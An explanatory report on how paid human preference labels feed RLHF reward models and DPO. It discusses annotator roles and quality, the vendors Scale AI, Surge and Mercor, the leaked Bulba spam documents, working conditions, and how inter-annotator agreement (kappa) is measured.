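# Quality, expertise and incentives of commercial preference-data annotators

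## How a paid comparison becomes a training signal

Preference annotation is paid work in which people compare a language model's answers and record which one is better. AI developers train their models on those records. An annotator is anyone a company pays to judge, compare or write model answers for training or evaluation. A preference pair is one prompt with two candidate answers. The preference label is the annotator's recorded choice, sometimes with a strength such as "slightly better". Developers buy these labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts this difference among the core reasons the data work so well.

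The developer commissions the labels and agrees the instructions with a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their output. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Scale AI, Appen and Outlier as examples. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the standard recipe, OpenAI recruited 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI and trained them itself, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for its Claude Opus 4.8 model has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, quotes it as stating that Anthropic "partners with data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to Lambert, a small contract is worth about $500,000 and involves weekly deliveries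 for six weeks.

### One pair, from prompt to changed weights

Lambert uses the example of a user asking how to improve the quality of their sleep. Answer A is a long plan with headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. Answer B is a single sentence about regular hours, less caffeine late in the day and a dark, quiet bedroom. Ideally, both answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models tend to answer differently and a comparison between another model's answers is less useful for training this one.

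The annotator reads both answers and chooses between them, often on a scale. Anthropic's early work used eight steps from strongly A to strongly B, with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to a binary choice before training the reward model, so slight and strong preferences were recorded identically. The label is also purely relative. Both answers may contain errors, and "A over B" is still sound if A contains fewer.

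From many such records the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns any prompt and answer into one number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, ties those numbers to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that an annotator picks A. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the difference between scores matters. For each pair, training lowers −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen answer's score is much higher.

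Suppose that 100 annotators label the sleep pair and 70 of them prefer A. Write d for the score gap. The average loss is then

L(d) = −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d)

and its slope is σ(d) − 0.7. The loss reaches its lowest point where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. A 90% majority would give a gap of about 2.2, and an even split a gap of zero. If all 100 chose A, no finite gap would minimise the loss, and the score difference would keep growing for as long as training on that pair went on. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

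Real datasets seldom have 100 votes on one pair. In the standard set-up that Liu and colleagues describe, each pair has a single label, which is treated as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If the reward model gets near 0.85, it does so by pooling many similar pairs.

The final step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty with strength β keeps the model near its starting point. Lambert shows that, in the ideal solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). For the sleep pair, this multiplies the odds of A against B by (7/3)^(1/β), which is 2.3 at β = 1 and about 4,800 at β = 0.1. A 70% majority among annotators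 can therefore become near-unanimity in the model's output. Actual training only approximates this solution, but it generally shifts the odds in the same direction. The reward model also scores many answers that no annotator sees, so a habit annotators showed on the pairs they judged can affect those answers too.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method (DPO) that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses a simple cross-entropy loss and replaces r with β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. The labels matter just as much as they do with a reward model, because the language model has nothing else to learn the preference from.

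Besides human labels, developers now train on tasks with automatically checkable answers and use language models to make some of the comparisons. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that model-generated text has largely replaced human-written example answers, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference labels as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know how much of each kind of data developers use. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data together with their collection methods, so most evidence about commercial labels comes from partial views or from related settings.

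### Four ways for a label to go wrong

The 70–30 split on the sleep pair could have come about in quite different ways, all of which would give a score gap of 0.85.

Some annotators may not have been paying attention. Liu and colleagues model this by assuming that an annotator either judges a given pair carefully or picks at random. Tiredness or lack of expertise can cause random choices, so the model does not assume bad intent. If every careful annotator would choose A and 60 of 100 labels are random, A still gets 70 votes on average, made up of 40 careful votes and half of the other 60. Such carelessness narrows the gap in votes between the two responses but does not, on average, reverse it.

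A shared systematic error is harder to remove. Perhaps the 70 chose A because it was long and had headings, and would have chosen it even if its advice had been worse. More labels would only estimate the wrong gap more precisely, and annotators who share the error agree with one another. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer among the features that sway annotators. He traces the tastes for flattery, length and formatting to much the same cause, something in people that labelling instructions often fail to cover, but considers the last two easier to detect and correct in training.

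Annotators may also disagree without either side making a mistake, which is called a diverging preference. Some people with a sleep problem want a plan and others want a sentence. Liu and colleagues consider such disagreement normal in preference data, where there is typically no "true label". The fault, if it is one, arises when the pipeline reduces the two groups to one score. A gap of 0.85 doesn't record who wanted which answer, and with a small β the 30 who wanted a sentence get the plan as reliably as the 70 who wanted the plan.

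Finally, the annotator may have pasted both answers into a chatbot and submitted its choice. Developers openly use models as judges, and Lambert reads the academic work as showing that preference data from models performs comparably to human data. The larger problem is that the buyer does not know a model did the judging. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. When several annotators consult the same model, the buyer has paid for several opinions and received roughly one, with that model's biases. In the data, this looks much like a systematic error shared by the annotators, and the buyer can mistake it for unusually consistent human work.

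### What makes an annotator good

Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but that figure has a definite meaning only once someone has decided whose choice counts as correct. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers have mostly not decided this, because they use annotators in three different roles and rarely say which one they intend.

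In the first role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. InstructGPT is the clearest example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". They compared applicants' rankings with their own and applied a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. On this view, a designer who disagrees with an annotator's label has no reason to keep it.

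Annotators can also supply evidence about something that doesn't depend on what the designers want. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant in this category. Its researchers let crowdworkers interpret the two words for themselves, chose workers mainly for the sophistication of their dialogues, and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few who did very poor work. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

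In the remaining role, authority, an annotator's choice binds the designers because of whom the annotators represent, whether or not the choice reflects anything else. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. The authority belongs to the group, not to any single annotator. It comes from random or representative selection, and probably also requires the developer's consent to be bound.

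Each role has its own test of a good annotator. A developer can measure inter-annotator agreement (how often different people give the same label to the same item) or mix golden questions (tasks with a known answer) in with the ordinary tasks.

| Role | Who counts as a good annotator | Does filtering by agreement make sense? | Coyne's example of a fitting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Someone who answers as the designers would | Yes, and so do golden questions that the designers answer themselves | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
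| Evidence about facts | Someone with knowledge of the subject | Yes, as a sign that annotators are converging on the fact | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A member of a representative pool, or someone who knows what the community thinks | No, since the spread of opinion is the thing to measure | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? |
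| Authority for a population | A randomly chosen member of a representative group | No, since it silences people whose say is supposed to count | Should the model take a stance on a politically disputed question? |

How to interpret the 70 to 30 split on the sleep pair depends on the annotators' role. If the designers want short answers, the 30 who chose B are the good annotators and the majority is wrong. If the annotators are judging which answer gives sounder medical advice, the minority is probably mistaken, as long as they all know something about sleep and judged independently. If the comparison is a survey of what users like, the split is the finding, and removing the 30 would falsify it. If the annotators have the authority to decide, majority rule may settle the matter, or fairness may require some protection for the minority. Coyne leaves that to further moral argument.

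Agreement among annotators supports a factual claim only to the extent that their errors are independent. Their errors aren't independent if they share a preference for long answers or use the same chatbot. A vendor that keeps the annotators who agree most may then be selecting for that shared bias.

Coyne also finds the roles mixed within single projects. InstructGPT labellers had instructions to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but these didn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own view or the public's. He suggests that this vagueness may partly explain low agreement in the field. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it, and his cases are published research papers, several of them from 2022 or earlier, rather than vendors' current operations. He proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions, with a pipeline suited to each.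 That would cost more and wouldn't settle how much weight each dimension should get in the final reward, though a single pipeline also sets those weights implicitly.

Commercial work seems closest to the first role. The buyer negotiates long instructions, and the natural measure of quality is how closely annotators follow them. Vendors do not ordinarily recruit the representative samples that authority would require, and Coyne notes that few datasets have them. Domain experts, people with a degree or professional experience in the subject of the task, fit this role less neatly, because a developer that pays a physician to compare two answers about dosage presumably wants to learn something its own staff do not know. Coyne allows that the two aims can coexist, since the designers may simply want annotators to get the facts right. But then the developer has to select for medical knowledge,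 and if it drops physicians who disagree with golden answers written by its own non-medical staff, it may lose the corrections it was paying for.

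## What documents and workers' accounts show about the vendors

A recruiter usually has to accept a physician before the physician can label data for a developer. A reviewer at the vendor may then send a label back for another attempt, and the developer may still filter it out after delivery. Vendors seldom publish what happens at these stages, so outsiders rely on the few customers that describe what they bought, on leaked files, and on what annotators tell reporters and researchers.

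### From recruitment to delivery

NVIDIA, which makes chips and also trains language models, is one customer that did describe its purchase. It bought ratings through Scale AI and released them as a public dataset. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains how the team made it. The team threw out about 20% of a larger set of prompts, which left 10,459, about half from Scale AI and the rest from templates. One of NVIDIA's models then wrote four answers to each prompt.

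Scale AI supplied about 200 annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, all in the United States. Candidates first did preliminary assignments, including an English test. Those who qualified took a training course for the task, which ended with a test on 35 sample answers. They then scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because they scored each answer by itself, HelpSteer is not strictly a set of preference labels, but a developer can derive one by taking the higher-rated of two answers to the same prompt. NVIDIA preferred single ratings because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Four answers make six pairs, and eight make 28.

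Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation and also ran automated checks. NVIDIA then did its own quality assurance and ended up with 37,120 samples. Four answers to each of 10,459 prompts would make 41,836, so about 11% of the possible samples were lost. The paper does not report how much of this loss came from Scale's checks and how much from NVIDIA's, so it is unclear whether Scale's reviewers caught most of the bad samples or left many for NVIDIA to find.

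The ratings did help train a model. NVIDIA's best version, trained on HelpSteer and an open dataset by volunteers, scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. Without HelpSteer, the score was 6.9. The labels therefore carried real information, but even quite noisy labels can produce a gain like this, and NVIDIA was describing a project that had gone well.

HelpSteer is now three years old, and its annotators needed little more than good English and a short course. Newer projects follow much the same steps but use more software in hiring and set harder tasks. Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who took work from Mercor, a vendor that specialises in professionals. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV. A few weeks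 later Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer). Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". Commercial work seems closest to the role in which annotators extend the designers' judgement, but Katya could not know who the designers were. She had written instructions and had to guess when they did not cover a case.

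The basic task at Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI now recruits much of its workforce, is to compare two models' answers to the same prompt. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* quotes the general instructions, which are to read a conversation, evaluate both answers, decide which is better and explain why. A Spanish mathematician who works there added that he often writes the prompt himself on a set topic, and that at least one of the two answers has to contain an error. He then scores each answer on the project's criteria and picks a winner.

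The rule about errors makes sense for the developer because it learns little from questions its model already answers well. But the rule also skews the pairs towards questions the model gets wrong, or that the annotator can make it get wrong, so they don't represent what users ask. An annotator who is paid per accepted task and can't find a genuine error has some reason to claim a doubtful one, and the reviewer then has to know the subject well enough to notice.

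### Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

The three best-known vendors describe their workforces in numbers that are hard to compare. According to La Nación, Outlier claims on its website to have more than 900,000 registered "experts" in 52 countries and to have paid them more than $600 million. That averages roughly $670 each over the platform's whole history, so most of them can only have done very little work. A study of 35 European contributors by DiPLab, a Paris research group, and the technical group Reversing.Works found that they earned an average of €1,214 a month, ranging from about €100 to more than €4,000. Those 35 are plainly not typical of everyone registered.

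Mercor's figures need the same care. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. The Swedish business site Dagens PS cites an average rate of $111 an hour from Mercor's own pages. Together, these figures imply that contractors earn an average of about $133 a day, for a little over an hour's work. Most people on Mercor's projects presumably work a few hours a week or are waiting for more work.

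Dagens PS also relays a Fast Company interview in which Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, claimed that the company had a network of more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, a weak source, gives the company's claim as more than five million experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports Mercor's claim that it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. Two per cent of five million is 100,000, so the two figures would be consistent if the larger one counted all applicants, but this is a guess.

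A low acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality, because a vendor can lower it by attracting more applicants. Mercor pays $250 for a successful referral. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says this has contributed to a flood of job postings on LinkedIn. The interview is useful only if it picks out people who label well. On Reddit, Bianet found applicants with doctorates who could see no pattern in who got in. Rejected applicants are not the best judges of the interview, but to show that they are wrong, Mercor would have to publish its interview scores alongside the quality of the labels its hires later produced.

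Surge AI is the hardest of the three to assess. Sacra's *Meta Deal Opens Opportunity for Surge*, a piece of investor research, describes about 50,000 vetted contractors, whom customers can select by language and subject. Dagens PS, citing Fast Company, reports that Surge counts its gig workers in the hundreds of thousands. The smaller figure may cover only vetted workers, and the larger one everyone on its platforms. Sacra also lists Surge's quality controls, which include agreement scores, a trust rating for each worker and, according to *Surge gains from independence and quality*, systems for sending work back to be redone.

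*The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* rates the public primary evidence on Surge as thinner than that on some of its peers. Surge's reputation for quality seems to rest mainly on its sales, which have passed $1 billion without venture capital. Customers who keep paying presumably find the data useful, but they do not publish the flaws they find. As already described, agreement scores can also reward a shared bias.

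Advertised pay is very high for some professions. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists Surge postings at $300 to $500 an hour for management consultants and investment bankers, and up to $1,000 for partners in venture capital firms. Mercor offered a psychiatrist up to $350. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400. These are top rates for people with scarce expertise. Mercor has given its own average as $105, $111 and $125 in different statements, and its compilation of salary data from job sites gives about $31 for AI trainers in general.

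Outlier's rates vary with country as well as profession. Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, compares that rate with a maximum of $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and $12.50 for work in Swahili. Cook overstates the case by describing the doctor's work and the Tagalog work as the same. One advertisement requires a physician and the other a Tagalog speaker, so the 24-fold gap reflects both medical qualifications and location. Scale told Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, that rates reflect skills, project details and location, and that contributors know them before accepting a task.

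| | Scale AI (Outlier) | Surge AI | Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Company's figure: over 900,000 registered | About 50,000 vetted, according to Sacra; hundreds of thousands, according to Fast Company | Company's figures: about 30,000 at work, over 100,000 in its network |
| Selection | Tests and training that differ by project | Skill filters, agreement scores and trust ratings | AI video interview; company's figure: 1–2% accepted |
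| Highest advertised hourly pay found | $180 (US physician) | $1,000 (venture capital partner) | $350 (psychiatrist) |
| Other pay figures | Up to $7.50 for Tagalog, up to $12.50 for Swahili | $300–500 for consultants and bankers | Company's average: $105–125 |
| Public evidence on data quality | One documented dataset, leaked files, reported customer complaints | Thin, and mostly from investor research | Mostly workers' accounts |

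Ranking the three vendors by their number of scandals is unsafe, because the vendor with the worst press in the last row is also the one outsiders know most about.

### The Bulba documents

The most detailed leak concerns Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what Inc. magazine found in internal documents on a programme named "Bulba Experts", in which experts in various subjects were supposed to produce data to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with "spam", the documents' term for gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning explanations of reasoning that a chatbot had written.

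Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people got paid anyway, because there were too few reviewers to catch them all. Some of those who lost their accounts came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Clients had asked for people with particular degrees, but a former queue manager, whose job was to review and approve the work, said that nobody verified the degrees. A former contributor said, "They just hired everybody who could breathe." The queue manager also recalled that Scale's allocation team once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single team.

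Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This excludes honest workers and does little to stop dishonest ones who already use VPNs. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect chatbot text.

Scale disputed the story. A spokesperson told Inc. that it was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be true. Scale's memos show that it had noticed the spam, and it could have received many spam submissions without passing them on to customers.

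The gap between the two depends on a number that nobody outside Scale and Google has. Let s be the share of submissions that are spam and c the share of spam that reviewers catch. If they reject no honest work, the share of spam in the delivery is

d = s(1 − c) / (1 − sc)

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of submissions are spam. If reviewers catch 95% of it, about 2% of the delivered data is spam. If they catch half, about 18% is. Inc.'s documents and interviews suggest that the share of spam in submissions was large for a time. They do not show how much of it reviewers caught, and whether the spam was a nuisance or a serious fault depends almost entirely on that.

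The catch rate must also have differed between kinds of spam. Anyone can recognise gibberish, but spotting false information takes someone who knows the subject, and the programme was short of such people. Fluent machine-written reasoning is even harder to spot. The spam that got through probably contained a disproportionate share of plausible mistakes and chatbot prose, which are more likely than gibberish to cause systematic errors in training.

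Careless preference labels are even harder to detect. Much of the spam in the documents was written text, which a reviewer can read. A random click on a scale looks like a careful one and matches the careful choice about half the time. A reviewer can catch it only by redoing the comparison or by reading the explanation, if the project asks for one. So if text spam overwhelmed Bulba's reviewers, careless comparisons could have gone undetected more easily, though the documents as Inc. described them do not show that this happened.

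Bulba was not representative of everything Scale sold, and a buyer who knows only the vendor's name knows rather little about the labels. HelpSteer, which came out in 2023 while the Bulba trouble was under way, used 200 tested annotators and two reviews per item, whereas hundreds of spammers arrived at once on Bulba. Both projects apparently used the same platform, Remotasks. NVIDIA's ethics statement names the Remotasks support team as the body that handled annotators' complaints, and Remotasks was also one of the platforms that supplied Bulba's contributors.

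### What Meta's researchers reportedly thought

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025. A few months later, TechCrunch reported that researchers in TBD Lab, the Meta unit that builds its most advanced models, considered Scale's data low-quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed that Scale's product had quality problems. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025) treats the report as confirmation that Scale had sold a story about expertise. The post is hardly neutral, since it compares the deal to a Ponzi scheme. Its host, the sociologist Antonio Casilli, also co-directs DiPLab, which carried out the study of 35 Outlier workers.

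The researchers' reported view is in one respect better evidence about Scale's labels than other customers' departures. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* attributes large clients' departures to Meta's stake, because Meta's rivals do not want to give their unreleased outputs and test criteria to a company that Meta half owns. Google's exit is therefore weak evidence about the labels. Meta's own staff had no such worry and, if anything, had a reason to favour Scale. However, the critics were anonymous, and TechCrunch published no error rate or comparison of datasets. "Low quality" can also mean that labels are wrong, that tasks are too easy, or that the data no longer improve a strong model.

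Casilli's post also summarises a year-long investigation by Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan news organisation. Vendors reportedly recruited thousands of highly qualified people as "AI tutors", who then sat idle for months while others continued the work on minimal wages. If that is accurate, the number of doctorates on a platform is nearly useless to a buyer, who needs to know the qualifications of the people who labelled its own batch.

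### Time, training and removal

Most other evidence comes from annotators. The largest US sample is in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, an organisation that campaigns on the technology industry's effects on workers. They surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 at length. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year.

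Many respondents work to an average estimated time, a target for how long a task should take, and more than half of these felt that it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent reported that they regularly get tasks for which they have had too little training. The report also has chapters on unpaid training time, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. Two-thirds of respondents spend at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% receive pay when no tasks are available.

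It's unclear how far this applies to preference annotation, because "data worker" is a broad term, and one of the people the report quotes rates Google search results. There is also no public register of data workers from which to draw a random sample, and people with grievances may be more likely to answer a union's survey. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points around the 87%. That figure is so high that the sample would have to be very lopsided for inadequate training to be rare among US data workers, but it would be unwise to quote it as the rate for annotators at Surge or Mercor.

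Accounts from the expert platforms are fewer and more detailed. Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, who worked through a vendor on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed per task, and workers earned nothing for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time, and Victoria's billed hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Some team leaders had "No DMs!" in their status messages. Her colleagues said they worried that one badly rated task would end their contracts.

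Such a project could damage labels in more than one way. An annotator who runs out of time can guess, which adds random noise. Perhaps more likely, she judges by something she can check quickly, such as length or layout, and other hurried annotators will do the same, which adds a consistent bias. If nobody explains the rubric and a reviewer decides who stays, annotators have reason to predict what the reviewer likes. Their labels would then agree more but reflect less of their own judgement. These are inferences from the working conditions, and Victoria's account does not mention anyone checking her labels.

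Dzieza spoke to more than 30 platform workers. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), almost all of them described growing demands, shrinking time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and within days the same work reappeared under another name at $16. Almost Social (2026) reproduces a scene from the English original in which work arrives at seven in the evening. One worker asks how long the tasks will last, and another also wants to know, to work out whether there will be time to sleep. Nobody answers, and the group exchanges tips for staying awake. Liu and colleagues' model includes tiredness as a cause of random choices, and here the tiredness results from how the vendor releases tasks.

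Work can also stop without warning. Mercor paused Katya's first project after she had worked for two days and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory session due to start 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. The Daily Dot's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors* reports that Scale dropped more than 1,000 people by email, which the company attributed to a "shift in business strategy". Outlier's terms, as Cook quotes them, allow it to close an account without notice "for any reason" and to withhold some or all of the pay owed if it finds a violation. Dagens PS mentions a worker who lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid earnings after being accused of cheating, which the worker denies.

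Ending annotators' work suddenly hurts the buyer as well as raising questions of fairness. Annotators get better at a project's rubric as they use it, so a vendor that dissolves a team and recruits another for similar work loses that experience. Rapid hiring also makes screening harder, as the 800 spammers at Bulba suggest. Vendors do need to be able to remove spammers, but the clause that allows this also lets them remove careful workers who disagreed with a reviewer, and outsiders cannot tell how often each happens.

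The vendors dispute some of these accounts. Scale denies breaking the law, although it and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California. The judge had yet to give final approval in mid-November 2026, according to Infobae. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports that several Outlier workers complained of earning less than recruiters had promised, which the company disputes. Scale says contributors opt into its monitoring tool, which records time and screen activity on certain projects. Mercor also uses its tracking software to look for contractors who use AI to do the critiquing, and its spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some. Some workers were positive about the work. Katya enjoyed her first project and thought it paid well, and one Mercor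 contractor said they would never again make as much money, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

### How much reaches a trained model

Leaks and interviews can show that a practice exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Inc.'s report is strong evidence that vendors do not always verify degrees, and dozens of similar accounts suggest that short time limits are not just one manager's mistake. But people leak documents about projects that went wrong, and have no reason to call a reporter about a project in which competent annotators followed the instructions. Confidentiality agreements further limit the sample to workers who are willing to break them or have little left to lose.

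Checking interviews against other evidence is better than conducting more of them. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) combines interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, with analysis of web traffic and annotation instructions, to compare workers' accounts with what the platforms did and asked for. DiPLab's 35 participants similarly shared their computers' network traffic. Both methods can confirm what a platform collects or demands, but neither produces an error rate for labels, which neither study set out to measure.

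Annotators and developers also each see only part of the process. An annotator sees the task, the time limit and sometimes a reviewer's score, but not which labels the vendor delivers. The developer sees the delivered labels but not the rejected work, and may then discard items, as NVIDIA did, or give more weight to annotators it trusts. Any bad labels that remain go into training with many thousands of others, and their effect depends on whether their errors cancel out or point the same way. Estimating the harm to the model would require a figure for each of these steps, and the public accounts give at most a rough idea of the first, annotation.

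The vendors' reassurances also lack evidence about label quality. Scale's reply about Bulba would be convincing if it included the share of submissions that reviewers rejected and an audit of those they passed. In principle, an auditor could simply draw a random sample of the delivered labels, have qualified people label the same items without seeing the original answers, and count the differences. Some of those differences will be diverging preferences rather than errors, so the auditor would also need several new labels per item to measure how often careful people disagree. Anyone can do this with HelpSteer, because NVIDIA released it, but only Scale and Google have the data for Bulba.

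## How often annotators agree with one another

Only one annotator rated each answer in HelpSteer, so the dataset can't be used to check whether a second person would have given the same scores. NVIDIA asked for at least three annotators per item in its later datasets, which makes it possible to calculate inter-annotator agreement. Papers on preference data commonly offer this measure as evidence of quality. The values for the datasets below run from 0.27 to 0.89. Much of that range comes from differences in the question annotators were asked and in which labels researchers removed before calculating agreement.

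### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Luck accounts for some of it, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa takes out the part that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator chose A as often as they actually did, but at random.

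Suppose two annotators each choose A half the time. By chance they would both pick A on a quarter of pairs and both pick B on another quarter, so p_e is 0.5. If they agree on 70% of pairs, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. At 63% agreement, it is 0.13 / 0.5, or 0.26. If both annotators chose A 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, and 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06.

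Fairly good annotators can produce seemingly low kappa values like 0.4. Suppose every pair of responses has a right answer, equally likely to be A or B, and two annotators each choose it independently with probability q. Kappa then equals (2q − 1)². A kappa of 0.4 corresponds to annotators who are right 82% of the time, and 0.26 to annotators who are right 75% of the time.

Preference data may satisfy neither assumption. If every pair in a dataset split people 70 to 30, as the sleep pair does, two annotators would agree on 58% of pairs. Kappa would be 0.16, even if every annotator knew exactly what they wanted.

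For labels with a strength or a score, the papers discussed here use the quadratic-weighted form:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two annotators' labels for the same item, and D_e is the average squared difference expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 therefore counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the weighted form because it gives larger disagreements more weight.

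On a preference scale, weighted kappa can penalise annotators who disagree about which response is better no more than annotators who disagree only about how much better it is. For example, if one annotator marks A "slightly better" and another marks B "slightly better", the penalty is no larger than if they had marked A "slightly better" and "much better". Only the first disagreement remains when a developer reduces the labels to binary choices.

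Weighted kappa also falls when the items being rated differ little from one another. HelpSteer2's final kappa is 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.428 for coherence, though a rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that two annotators' coherence scores were at least as close together as their helpfulness scores. Coherence has the lower kappa because nearly every answer was coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4.

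### The published figures

For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US annotators, whom NVIDIA engaged through Scale AI, scored two answers to each prompt. In the same tasks, they also compared the two answers directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released those comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators had six options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no tie. They could also mark both answers as invalid.

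*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset that uses the same rating scale and is more than four times as large. It has 40,476 samples, each rated by three to five annotators from a pool of over 6,400 in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding tasks, and another vendor, Translated, supplied those for other languages. The science annotators needed a relevant degree, the coding annotators needed software engineering experience, and Translated's annotators had to be fluent in the language. All of them could use a search engine but not a language model, and had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words.

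MultiPref, a dataset hosted by the Allen Institute for AI, came from 189 annotators on Prolific, a recruitment site. Four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could declare a tie. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated agreement from all the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out.

| Dataset | What the label is | Filtering before the calculation | Weighted kappa |
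|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Direct choice, ties allowed | None | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difference between two helpfulness scores | None | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Direct choice, no ties | None | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Direct choice, no ties | Three closest labels kept, wide disagreements dropped | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Direct choice, no ties | As above, and pairs averaging about zero dropped | 0.878 |
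| HelpSteer3-Preference | Direct choice, no ties | Three closest labels kept, wide disagreements dropped | 0.890 |

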